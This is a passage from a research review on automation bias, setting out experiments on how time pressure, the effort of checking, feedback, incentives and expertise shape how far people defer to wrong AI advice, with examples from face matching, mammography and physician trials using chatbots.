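An experiment with longer puzzles found a clear effect of time pressure. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked people to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The screen listed the alien's symptoms and rules that linked symptoms to medicines. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but worse one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time, and gave a short explanation. Some participants saw the recommendation before they answered. Others answered first, then saw it and could change their answer.

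In the main experiment, 316 people each worked for 20 minutes, either with or without timers. The timers showed how much of the session was left and counted down a recommended 60 seconds for each alien. When the 60 seconds ran out, the numbers just turned red and went below zero. This mild pressure had a large effect on people who saw the advice first. With timers, they gave the AI's answer in 59% of the cases where it was wrong or second-best, compared with 41% without. Among people who answered before seeing the advice, the rate was 44% with timers and 36% without, a difference that Swaroop and colleagues describe as marginal.

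Relying more on the AI helped the hurried participants save time with little loss of accuracy. When the advice came first, the timers cut the average time per alien from 76 seconds to 41, while the average score fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, on a scale where the best medicine scored 1 and an acceptable one 0.5. Without AI, the average score fell from 0.66 to 0.51. For someone with a queue of patients, following the AI more often may have been a reasonable way to save time.

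The 41% rate among people without timers is also hard to interpret. Half of the AI's faulty recommendations were for medicines that would work, but less well than another. Someone who accepted one of these may have checked that the medicine worked without comparing it with every alternative. People without timers also had some reason to rush, because the task was to treat as many aliens as possible in the session, and the best performer in each condition won a bonus.

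In an earlier version of the experiment, the same 159 participants alternated between timed and untimed shifts and showed no reliable difference between the two. Those who saw the advice first followed faulty recommendations 56% of the time with timers and 51% without. Swaroop and colleagues noticed that people who began without timers were faster in their second untimed shift, which followed a timed one, and behaved much as they had under time pressure. Practice could explain some of the extra speed. But if habits learned under time pressure persist, a radiologist who stops checking carefully during a busy morning may not start again in a quiet afternoon.

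Older target-detection experiments also found that people under time pressure depended more on an aid, and that this sometimes improved their results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated detector. Time pressure made them depend on it more, which improved their results when the detector was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes a similar result from Rice and Keller in 2009. People with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone, while people under pressure complied with it and did as well as the aid or better. The 2013 follow-up found that pressure helped less when the targets were easy to find.

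Rice and Keller's unhurried participants used their extra time to talk themselves out of good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. This can easily happen with a very accurate aid, because when a person disagrees with it, the person is usually wrong.

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that people relied more on an aid to compensate for having less time. The 45 participants, all novices, had either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or a knife in an X-ray image of a bag. They uncovered the image by moving a small window over it with the mouse, so the researchers could record how much of each bag they searched. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether there was a threat. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%.

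Rieger and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. Their own participants also had little to gain from the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% of the time with it. But when a bag contained no weapon, people with the aid stopped searching earlier and uncovered less of the image than people without it. The researchers found no reliable difference in this effect between the 5-second and 10-second groups.

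### More mistakes, more occasions to switch

Counting how often people change their answers can make hurried people look more deferential than they are. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 people to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. Each pair stayed on the screen for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. Participants gave a first answer, saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer. They could take as long as they liked to respond. The experimenters told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

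People changed their answers for 17.7% of the pairs they had seen for 2 seconds and 14.8% of those they had seen for 10. But people make more mistakes when they see two faces only briefly, so a good aid disagrees with them more often and they have more occasions to switch, as Hua and colleagues point out. Their reported averages imply that about 37% of first answers were wrong after 2 seconds and about 32% after 10. Wrong first answers were therefore about 15% more common after 2 seconds, and changes of answer about 20% more common. Most of the extra switching could come from the extra mistakes, even if people were no more willing to defer when the system contradicted them.

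The pairs of faces that the system judged wrongly offer a better test. After participants saw the system's verdict on these pairs, their accuracy fell by 44% of its starting level with 2 seconds of viewing, 45% with 5 seconds and 31% with 10. This fits the idea that haste increases deference, but the differences were not statistically significant, and each participant saw only two wrong verdicts at each viewing time. Any experiment with a realistic aid has this difficulty, because a useful aid makes few errors. At 92.3% accuracy, a participant would have to judge about 260 pairs to see 20 wrong verdicts.

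People were more likely to give way when they were less confident in their first answer. When the system was wrong, they switched to its answer in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, and in 6.7% of those where they had said "definitely".

The pathology experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions* also produced few cases to compare. The experts had a 10-second countdown for half of the 20 images, both when they worked alone and when they saw the AI's estimate. Negative consultations were equally common with and without the countdown, at 19 out of 280 each. In those cases, the final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though no more frequent. But the errors varied so much within each set of 19 that the difference could easily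 be due to chance.

The evidence is firmer that the experts gave the AI more weight when hurried. The average weight they gave it rose from 0.48 to 0.54, a statistically significant increase, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI's estimate and 1 means adopting it. Some of this increase may have been sensible, because people should give advice more weight when their own estimates are less accurate, and the countdown raised the experts' average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points when they worked alone.

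The formula for the best weight on advice shows roughly how much more the experts should have relied on the AI under the countdown. Suppose the experts and the AI were equally accurate without the countdown, so that the best weight was 0.5. If the AI's accuracy stayed the same and the experts' typical error grew from 13.6 to 15.3, their squared error would grow by about 27%, and the best weight would become 1.27 / (1.27 + 1), or 0.56. The weight the experts actually gave the advice rose by about the same amount. This calculation treats average errors as typical ones and relies on a guess about the AI's accuracy, so it can't prove that the experts adjusted correctly, but it shows that greater reliance under pressure need not mean greater bias.

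### Which part of the decision the clock cuts short

A time limit can restrict how long people look at the case, how long they weigh the advice, or both. Hua and colleagues limited only the time for looking. The photographs of faces disappeared before the system's verdict appeared, so even people who had 10 seconds to look could not check the verdict against them. The longer viewing time gave them a better first opinion to defend. The experiment therefore can't show how much it would help a radiologist to go back to the scan after seeing the program's label.

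In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) used a spatial reasoning task and a counting task, and separately varied how long people had before seeing the AI's suggestion and how long they had to weigh it. The effect of more time before the suggestion depended on the task. More time to weigh the suggestion made people more likely to follow it, the opposite of what one would expect if people deferred because they were rushed.

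The result makes sense if hurried people tend to keep whatever answer they already have. Cao and colleagues found that participants generally stuck to their first responses. People who have already answered need time to be persuaded, so a short deadline makes them less likely to switch, whether the advice is good or bad. When the advice comes first, the answer they already have is the AI's, and a short deadline makes them more likely to keep it. This would explain why Swaroop and colleagues found that haste had a large effect when the advice came first and a small one when it came second. The explanation is only partial, because the timers in that study also covered the first answer, and hurried people may have had less faith in an answer they had rushed.

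The source of the time pressure may matter too. Pathologists are usually short of time because they have many cases, and *Stuck on Suggestions* acknowledges that a fixed countdown may not reproduce this. Someone working through a long list of cases can spend 15 seconds on a hard image and 5 on an easy one, which a countdown prevents.

A longer time limit also has no effect on people who don't use the extra time. In the luggage experiment, people who had 10 seconds for each bag took an average of 4.8 seconds on the bags they judged correctly. Another 10 seconds would probably have made little difference to most of these decisions. Experiments that vary the limit measure the effect of having more time available, which could be smaller than the effect of using it.

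### Making people take the time

*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) reports an experiment in which 47 people from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, predicted whether students would pass a class. They saw ten facts about each student, such as past failures and absences, along with an AI's prediction. They practised on 15 students and then judged 36 more, with 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds for each. They could not move on to the next student until the time ran out. For eight of the students, the experimenters reversed the AI's correct prediction.

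The experiment tested a theory of anchoring in which people start from the AI's answer and adjust away from it step by step. Each step takes effort, so they stop at the first answer that seems plausible, and people with less time stop sooner. Consistent with the theory, participants disagreed with the reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. They disagreed with the AI's other predictions only about 10% of the time whatever the time limit, so extra time did not make them more likely to disagree in general.

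This is the best evidence that extra time can reduce deference to wrong advice, but it is not strong. Each participant saw only two reversed predictions at each time limit, and the margin of error almost includes no effect. Even when participants had to wait the full 25 seconds, they followed a third of the reversed predictions.

Some of that deference was reasonable given what the experimenters had told them. *Deciding Fast and Slow* describes a reviewer's judgement with a formula that, for a yes/no question, comes to this:

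odds of a pass = (odds from the facts)^α × (odds from the AI's prediction)^β × (prior odds)^γ

An ideal reviewer sets all three exponents to 1. A reviewer who anchors on the AI has a β greater than 1, which gives its prediction too much weight. Suppose the prior odds are even and the facts about a student favour a fail by 4 to 1, but the AI predicts a pass. The experimenters said that the AI was 85% accurate, which would make its prediction worth 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. An ideal reviewer who believed them would multiply 5.7 by 1/4, get odds of about 1.4 to 1 in favour of a pass, and follow the AI. But the predictions that participants saw in the test were right only 58.3% of the time, which makes each worth about 1.4 to 1. The odds of a pass would then be about 0.35 to 1, and the reviewer should overrule the AI. So people could follow wrong advice because they believed an inflated accuracy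 figure, even if they gave the AI no more weight than that figure justified.

A second experiment, with 479 people, tried to use the effect of time to improve decisions. This time the AI worked from seven facts about each student, while the participants saw three more. One group had 25 seconds per case when the AI was unsure and 10 seconds when it was confident. The extra time made almost no difference. When the AI was unsure and wrong, this group predicted correctly 37.5% of the time, compared with 36.4% for a group that always had about 18 seconds. Another group had the same timings as the first but also saw whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and it was right 43.8% of the time.

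People who worked without the AI, and had 25 seconds for every student, were right in 61.8% of those same cases. The group with the AI also had 25 seconds for these cases, so the time limit doesn't explain why seeing a wrong prediction lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points. Telling people that the AI was unsure reduced the drop to 18 points.

The extra time may have helped more in the first experiment because its reversed predictions were easier to catch. The AI's original predictions for those students were correct, so the facts on the screen usually pointed against the reversed ones. In the second experiment, the errors were the AI's actual mistakes, and some occurred in cases that were hard to judge from the available facts.

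### How much deference remains

The experiments used different measures, so the percentages in this table can be compared across a row but not down a column.

| Experiment | Measure | Less time | More time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment | Followed the chatbot's wrong answer after consulting it | 72.3% (30 seconds) | 74.6% (no limit) |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best | 59% (timers) | 41% (no timers) |
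| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or second-best | 44% (timers) | 36% (no timers) |
| *Deciding Fast and Slow*, first experiment | Agreed with a reversed prediction | 52% (10 seconds) | 33% (25 seconds) |
| Hua and colleagues | Relative fall in accuracy after a wrong verdict | 44% (2 seconds) | 31% (10 seconds) |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Negative consultations, as a share of all aided estimates | 7% (10 seconds) | 7% (no countdown) |

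Time pressure often increases reliance on an aid, but much of the deference remains when the pressure is removed. Most rows suggest more deference under pressure, though only two of the differences are statistically reliable: the one for advice shown first in the alien puzzles and, narrowly, the one for reversed predictions. Deference did not fall close to zero in any row when people had more time. The rates in the last column exaggerate the bias because they include people who would have made the same mistake alone. The comparisons with people working alone allow for this, and people given wrong advice still got roughly 25 fewer answers right in every 100. In one comparison the people given advice had no time limit, and in the other they had the same limit as the unaided group.

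It is less certain how far this applies to people who have hours or days to decide. Except in the conditions with no time limit, participants had at most about a minute for each decision. They could also do little with extra time except think harder about what was already on the screen, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. A caseworker with a week can phone the claimant or ask for an old file. Extra time should help more if the caseworker uses it to gather new evidence.

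## Why people with time to check often do not

### The cost of a check

People in these experiments went on following wrong advice when they had time to question it. One possible reason is that a check takes effort, which a person with a free afternoon may still prefer to spend on something else. A check is worth making when

(chance the aid is wrong) × (chance a check finds the error) × (loss avoided) > cost of checking

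Suppose a benefits office uses an aid that errs in 2% of cases. A check finds half of those errors, and each error that gets through does harm equivalent to 600 minutes of work. A check then prevents an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 600 = 6 minutes of harm, so a two-minute check is worthwhile. But most of the harm falls on the claimant. If the caseworker bears only a tenth of it, the check is worth just 0.6 minutes to the caseworker. Deferring to the aid is then rational for the caseworker, even though each skipped check does other people an average of 5.4 minutes of harm. Spare time helps only if it makes the caseworker value those two minutes less.

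*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives a similar condition for someone who can either work out a case or accept the aid's answer. Let a right answer earn γ, a wrong one cost β, and the work of solving the case cost λ. If the person would be right with probability P_H and the aid with probability P_AI, the person gains more by accepting the aid's answer whenever

P_AI ≥ P_H − λ / (γ + β)

If a right answer earns £5, a wrong one loses £5 and checking takes £1 worth of effort, checking is worthwhile only when it raises the chance of being right by more than 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 90% of the time by checking therefore loses nothing on average by accepting the answers of an aid that is right only 80% of the time.

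A more accurate aid can even lead to more errors in the final decisions. Suppose a caseworker loses 60 minutes for each error that gets through, and a two-minute check finds 60% of errors. If the aid errs in 10% of cases, checking saves an average of 3.6 minutes per case, so the caseworker checks and 4% of cases end up wrong. If the aid errs in 5% of cases, checking saves only 1.8 minutes, less than the check takes, so the caseworker skips it and 5% end up wrong. Dell'Acqua found a similar pattern in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, where recruiters judged mathematical ability from résumés. According to Collins's summary in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did worse than those with a poorer one.

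Paying people for accuracy becomes more expensive as the aid improves. Suppose a check takes two minutes and finds half the errors. To make checking worthwhile, a worker must gain at least 200 minutes' pay per error caught if the aid errs in 2% of cases, and 2,000 minutes' pay if it errs in 0.2%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that the cost grows without limit as the aid improves if pay depends only on observed accuracy. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, uses a theoretical model to show that an organisation that wants its staff to make an effort may choose to invest less in the AI's reliability.

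The best experimental evidence that the effort of checking matters comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022), which reports five studies in which 731 people picked the true exit of a maze from four. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually 80%. People followed its wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. In the largest mazes, they followed fewer wrong suggestions when the AI's route was drawn on the maze, where they could see it cross a wall. A written list of the same turns did not help. In a version where the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 participants followed a wrong suggestion.

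Large mazes are also harder to solve, so some people may have checked and failed. But in a study with 114 people where the mazes stayed equally hard, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent, which suggests that at least some of their deference was a choice. At the study's basic pay of $12 an hour, even a perfect check was worth only about 0.6 seconds of a participant's time with the 1-cent bonus, and about 30 seconds with the 50-cent bonus. Many people probably tried harder than the bonus justified, because they wanted to be right.

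The main weakness of the effort account is that people do not always make useful checks even when checking is easy. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, 87% of participants used a fact-checking tool at least once, but over-reliance persisted. Some participants accepted answers without checking, and others asked the same chatbot to confirm its answer, which takes little effort but is unlikely to reveal an error.

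People may also save effort without giving the aid too much weight. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people put in less effort when the AI was confident. Yet overall they gave its predictions too little weight, partly because they were overconfident about their own information.

### A record of good advice

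People need some idea of how often an aid is wrong to judge whether checking it is worthwhile, and they may get that idea from experience. If the aid has been right for months, they may stop checking it.

Manzey and colleagues could test this because they recorded which readings their students opened in the simulated life-support system. In the first experiment, 42 students worked with an aid for three 40-minute blocks. Over time they opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential. They kept opening about 93.5% of the ones they needed to verify a diagnosis, so on the whole they had learned to check more efficiently. They checked less completely when checking took more work. Students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when two were enough, but completed only 91.1% of the necessary steps when they also had to adjust the system to rule out another fault.

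The second experiment compared good and bad experiences of the aid. Half of the 88 students saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start. Afterwards they opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others. At the end of the session, the aid gave another wrong diagnosis. Two of the 44 students who had seen the earlier error followed this diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. The experimenters had warned everyone that the aid could be wrong, so seeing it fail had an effect beyond that of the warning.

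A longer record of good advice made no significant difference. Six of 44 students followed the final wrong diagnosis after five correct ones in a row, and five of 44 did so after twenty. This gives little support to the idea that people gradually check less as an aid proves reliable, although a few hours in a laboratory can't show what happens over years. Manzey and colleagues suggest that skipping checks can reinforce itself, because a person who skips one usually suffers no harm. If an aid errs in 2% of cases, someone who skips 50 checks in a row has a 36% chance of missing no errors, and may never hear about any they do miss.

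People may defer to an aid before they have any experience of it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot. The experimenters told the chatbot which answer to argue for. In the first two experiments, when the chatbot disagreed with a student in their first conversation, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was right and 57% of the time if it was wrong. The students were not short of time, since they could spend up to five minutes on each conversation and used an average of 1.2 minutes in the first experiment.

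How much the chatbot's earlier mistakes affected students' reliance on it depended on feedback. On the fifth question, the chatbot always argued against an answer that the student had felt unsure about. Students who had learned the right answer after each conversation adopted the chatbot's answer 95% of the time if the chatbot had been right on the first four questions, and 61% of the time if it had been wrong on all four. In the second experiment, students received no feedback, and the rates were 90% and 89%.

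Low confidence does not explain this result. In a third experiment, the chatbot argued for the wrong answer to a final question that students had already answered correctly and with great confidence. With feedback, students gave in 67% of the time if the chatbot's earlier advice had been good and 21% of the time if it had been bad. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, which were not reliably different.

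Jones and colleagues conclude that trust starts high and people lose it when they see errors. Experience may also have shaped the students' trust, since most had probably used chatbots before. But the results suggest that a person who never learns how cases turned out may go on trusting a bad aid as much as a good one. Students without feedback judged that the chatbot that had made four errors was wrong more often than the one that had been right, but they still followed it just as much.

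### An answer on the screen

People decide whether they know enough to answer a question and what answer to give, and an aid may affect both decisions. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested this in five experiments with 3,132 people, reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). They asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI in the experiments almost always got wrong.

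In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a replication with pre-recorded AI answers, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also varied whether participants could earn money for accuracy. Some gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, participants saw the AI's answer without asking for it.

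| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Second, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Third, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Third, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fourth, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fourth, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

(The numbering counts the first experiment and its replication as one.)

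People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so they must have given up some answers they would have got right alone. They were also much more confident. In the second experiment, average confidence without payment was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it.

Payment helped only a little. In the third experiment, every question came with a reminder of the payment rule, under which people lost nothing by declining to answer. People without AI got 27% of questions right and 32% wrong, and lost an average of half a cent per question. People with AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of 6 cents per question.

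Under this payment rule, it makes sense for people to answer whenever they think their answer is more likely right than wrong. In the second experiment, people who had both the AI and the payment had an average confidence of 73.5. Given that confidence, many of them were right to answer, and their mistake was believing the AI's answer.

A simpler explanation may be that people trusted the AI. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the participants can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was almost always wrong. But the participants did not know that the experimenters had picked questions it would fail. Leading models often got most of the same questions right, so people used to those models had some reason to expect a good answer. Someone who has just received useful information should say "I don't know" less often.

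Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether people declined less often because they trusted the AI, because an available answer made it easier to commit, or because a fluent answer made them feel less doubt. An experiment with an AI that was usually right, and whose accuracy people knew, would help separate these explanations. The third experiment by Jones and colleagues suggests that the form of the advice matters. Students gave up a confident right answer 42% of the time after a conversation with the chatbot, but only 17% of the time after a one-line message that stated its answer without reasons.

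If a ready answer removes doubt, it also removes the usual reason for checking. Someone who might have opened a file or phoned a colleague when they didn't know the answer may see no need to once they feel 76% sure, however much time is left. The film experiments did not test this directly, because Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether people looked anything up.

### Sharing the responsibility

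The caseworker in the example skipped a check because most of the loss fell on someone else. People may also feel less responsible than they are because a system took part in the decision, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. A caseworker who would bear the full 600-minute loss but felt the software was half responsible might treat a check worth six minutes as if it were worth three.

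This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In Skitka's flight experiment, students who felt that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, but this was only a correlation. *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) measured the effect more directly, by comparing three ways of including an AI agent in a two-person discussion and asking people how much they had slackened off. Participants with strong preferences about the topic reported less slackening in one arrangement than in the other two, while their partners, whose preferences were more flexible, reported no difference. These are self-reports, and they do not show whether people would have tried harder without the AI.

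Marcoccia and colleagues also cite Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's finding that people rely less on an aid when they are accountable for accuracy. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could the effort of checking, since people have more reason to make that effort when errors have worse consequences for them. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to keep the penalties the same and change only how much responsibility people thought the system shared. Accountability can also encourage deference, as with the Canadian judges and lawyers who preferred risk scores because using them lowered their own professional risk.

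### Looking at the evidence without taking it in

Some people make the check and still miss the error. In the first life-support experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had made the check. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked without an aid got it right.

In the second experiment, Manzey and colleagues also asked students what they had seen. Of the 11 who accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the necessary readings. Of the five who had, only one could correctly report what the readings showed, and that student could give no clear reason for following the aid anyway. Three of the other four said a nitrogen flow had been normal, which would have fit the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much too low. Of the 77 students who caught the error, all but four could recall everything they had checked.

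Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look at something and fail to notice it. But the three students might have read the gauge correctly and then misremembered it in a way that fitted the decision they had just made. Four people are also too few to show how common the problem is. The students also had to record a carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared, so someone with one case and no interruptions might pay more attention.

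Still, this kind of failure would be hard to fix with time alone. People have no reason to spend spare time on a conflict until they notice it. In the first experiment, only the students who caught the error slowed down over the contradictory readings.

### Bored participants and long series of tasks

All this evidence comes from experiments, and the participants may have deferred because they were bored or had little to gain from being right. Marcoccia and colleagues gave participants a basic payment of only £0.30. Participants in many studies also did dozens of similar tasks in a row, unlike a doctor or chatbot user who considers one question at a time.

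Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, tested the effect of doing many tasks in one session. They asked 47 people to read 50 short biographies and match each one to one of five occupations. An AI predicted the occupation each time and was wrong once in every five tasks. Some participants did all 50 tasks in one session, while others did five at a time, with at least an hour between sessions.

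People became less careful as they worked through the tasks. Among participants who did all the tasks in a single session, the fitted rate of following wrong predictions rose from about 47% in the first five tasks to about 60% in the last five. When the AI gave no explanations, the time they spent on each biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Dividing the work into short sessions did not clearly reduce over-reliance, and one analysis found more of it. Participants complained about having so many sessions, so Zhang and colleagues suspect that the short sessions did not prevent boredom.

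Even at the start, before a long series could have tired them, people followed nearly half of the wrong predictions. They would have made some of these mistakes without the AI, and the study had no group without AI to establish how many, but boredom is unlikely to explain the rest.

Some of the automation bias found in studies may reflect participants' lack of motivation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias, though it counts one of them twice, and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used Mechanical Turk workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks that resembled their own work. A few studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find the bias, but the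 evidence for it was much weaker.

Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias may come from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly. But experts differ from crowd workers in knowledge as well as motivation. They can check advice more quickly and are more likely to find an error, so they would probably defer less even if neither group cared about the result. Experiments that pay the same kind of participants for accuracy better separate the effect of motivation from that of knowledge. Payment reduced deference in the maze and film experiments, and payment with feedback did so in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, but the problem remained in all of them.

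Small payments to crowd workers can't reproduce the stakes of a medical diagnosis. But the size of the stakes matters less than how much the decision-maker personally stands to gain or lose. A caseworker whose manager judges them by how many files they close, and who never hears about wrong decisions, may have only slightly more reason to check than a crowd worker.

Crowd workers can also use an aid well, even over a long series. Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022), in *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, recruited 132 people from Mechanical Turk to sort 256 distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. An AI showed its predictions for 192 of them. Each participant worked with one of three versions of the AI, which was either worse than people, about as good, or better. Participants did better with help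 from any of the versions, and those with the weakest AI did better than either they or the AI did alone. Their scores were close to what they would have achieved if they had always known whether to trust themselves or the AI.

Tejeda Lemus and colleagues concluded that there was no automation bias, but they defined it as always choosing the AI's answer. By that standard, someone who followed 65% of an aid's wrong advice, the average for students in the flight experiment, would not be biased either. The near-perfect combined scores are more convincing evidence, because substantial harmful deference of any kind would have lowered them.

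Several features of the task made checking easy. People are good at recognising everyday objects, so participants could check the AI's answer just by looking at the picture. They had to rate their confidence in every answer, which may have made them think again, and the display showed when the AI was unsure. They also learned the right answer after every picture, so they could find out how often the AI was wrong and on what kinds of image. A caseworker deciding whether a couple have really separated may have a week to do it, but cannot settle the question at a glance and may never learn the answer.

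## Doctors, officials and analysts: deference among professionals

Professionals know the work and their mistakes harm people, so they should resist wrong advice better than the students and crowd workers who took part in most of these experiments. Experience does help, but professionals still follow a good deal of wrong advice. They also reject a lot of advice that would have improved their decisions, which does more harm as the aids improve.

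Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where researchers can give doctors cases with known answers and plant errors in the advice.

### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Before language models, the usual figures came from *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review of 74 studies in healthcare and other fields. People changed a right answer to a wrong one (a "negative consultation") in 6% to 11% of cases. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by a relative 26%, so a doctor who errs in 20 cases out of 100 without advice would err in about 25 if the advice were wrong every time.

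The range for negative consultations looks low partly because it counts all cases, including those where the aid was right. The rate can be much higher when only wrong outputs are counted. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs.

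According to Romeo and Conti, Lyell and Coiera's 2017 review tied automation bias more to mental load than to juggling several tasks, and especially to how hard it is to verify that the aid is right. When an electrocardiogram takes years of training to interpret, an aid's reading of it is hard to verify even with plenty of time.

An experiment with mammograms produced much larger effects. In 2023, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each one in a BI-RADS category, part of a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was the work of a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion* gives the results by experience:

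| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm because it also includes the help radiologists got from correct suggestions. Without unaided readings for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the gap is harm.

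The table also shows that radiologists rejected about a fifth of the correct suggestions. On the last 40 mammograms, someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%. If the rates in the table held for those 40, inexperienced radiologists scored about 62% and very experienced ones about 71%. By this estimate, the inexperienced group did worse than the aid because they accepted most of its errors and rejected some of its correct suggestions.

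An aid can also cause errors by failing to flag something. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study in which the AI wrongly marked some cancer cases as clear. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, was 71% without that false reassurance and 39% with it. The researchers tracked the radiologists' eyes and found that they fixated less often and looked for less time when the AI had missed the cancer. The false reassurance seems to have shortened their search, so extra time would have helped only if they had chosen to use it.

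### Trials with language models

In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues let 44 physicians in Pakistan choose whether to consult a chatbot, as doctors can in practice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, or about 12 minutes each, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual resources. One group's recommendations were unaltered, while the other's contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

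Physicians who received error-free recommendations scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received recommendations with errors in three of the six cases. Their first diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the other group. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the difference in correct first diagnoses on the other three was about 29 percentage points.

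Not all of that difference is harm from the bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on the same cases. A physician who ignored the model would also have scored lower than one it had helped. The trial shows that bad advice is worse than good advice, but it can't show how much worse it is than no advice. It also lacked a group of physicians without AI training, so the training may have helped even though it did not prevent the errors.

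A newer trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used the same format with 72 physicians who had AI training and ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted errors in three of six cases. One group also saw figures on ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colour-coded rating of each recommendation, based on assessments from three other models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the other, but both received the planted errors, so the trial measures how much the added information helped, not the size of the bias.

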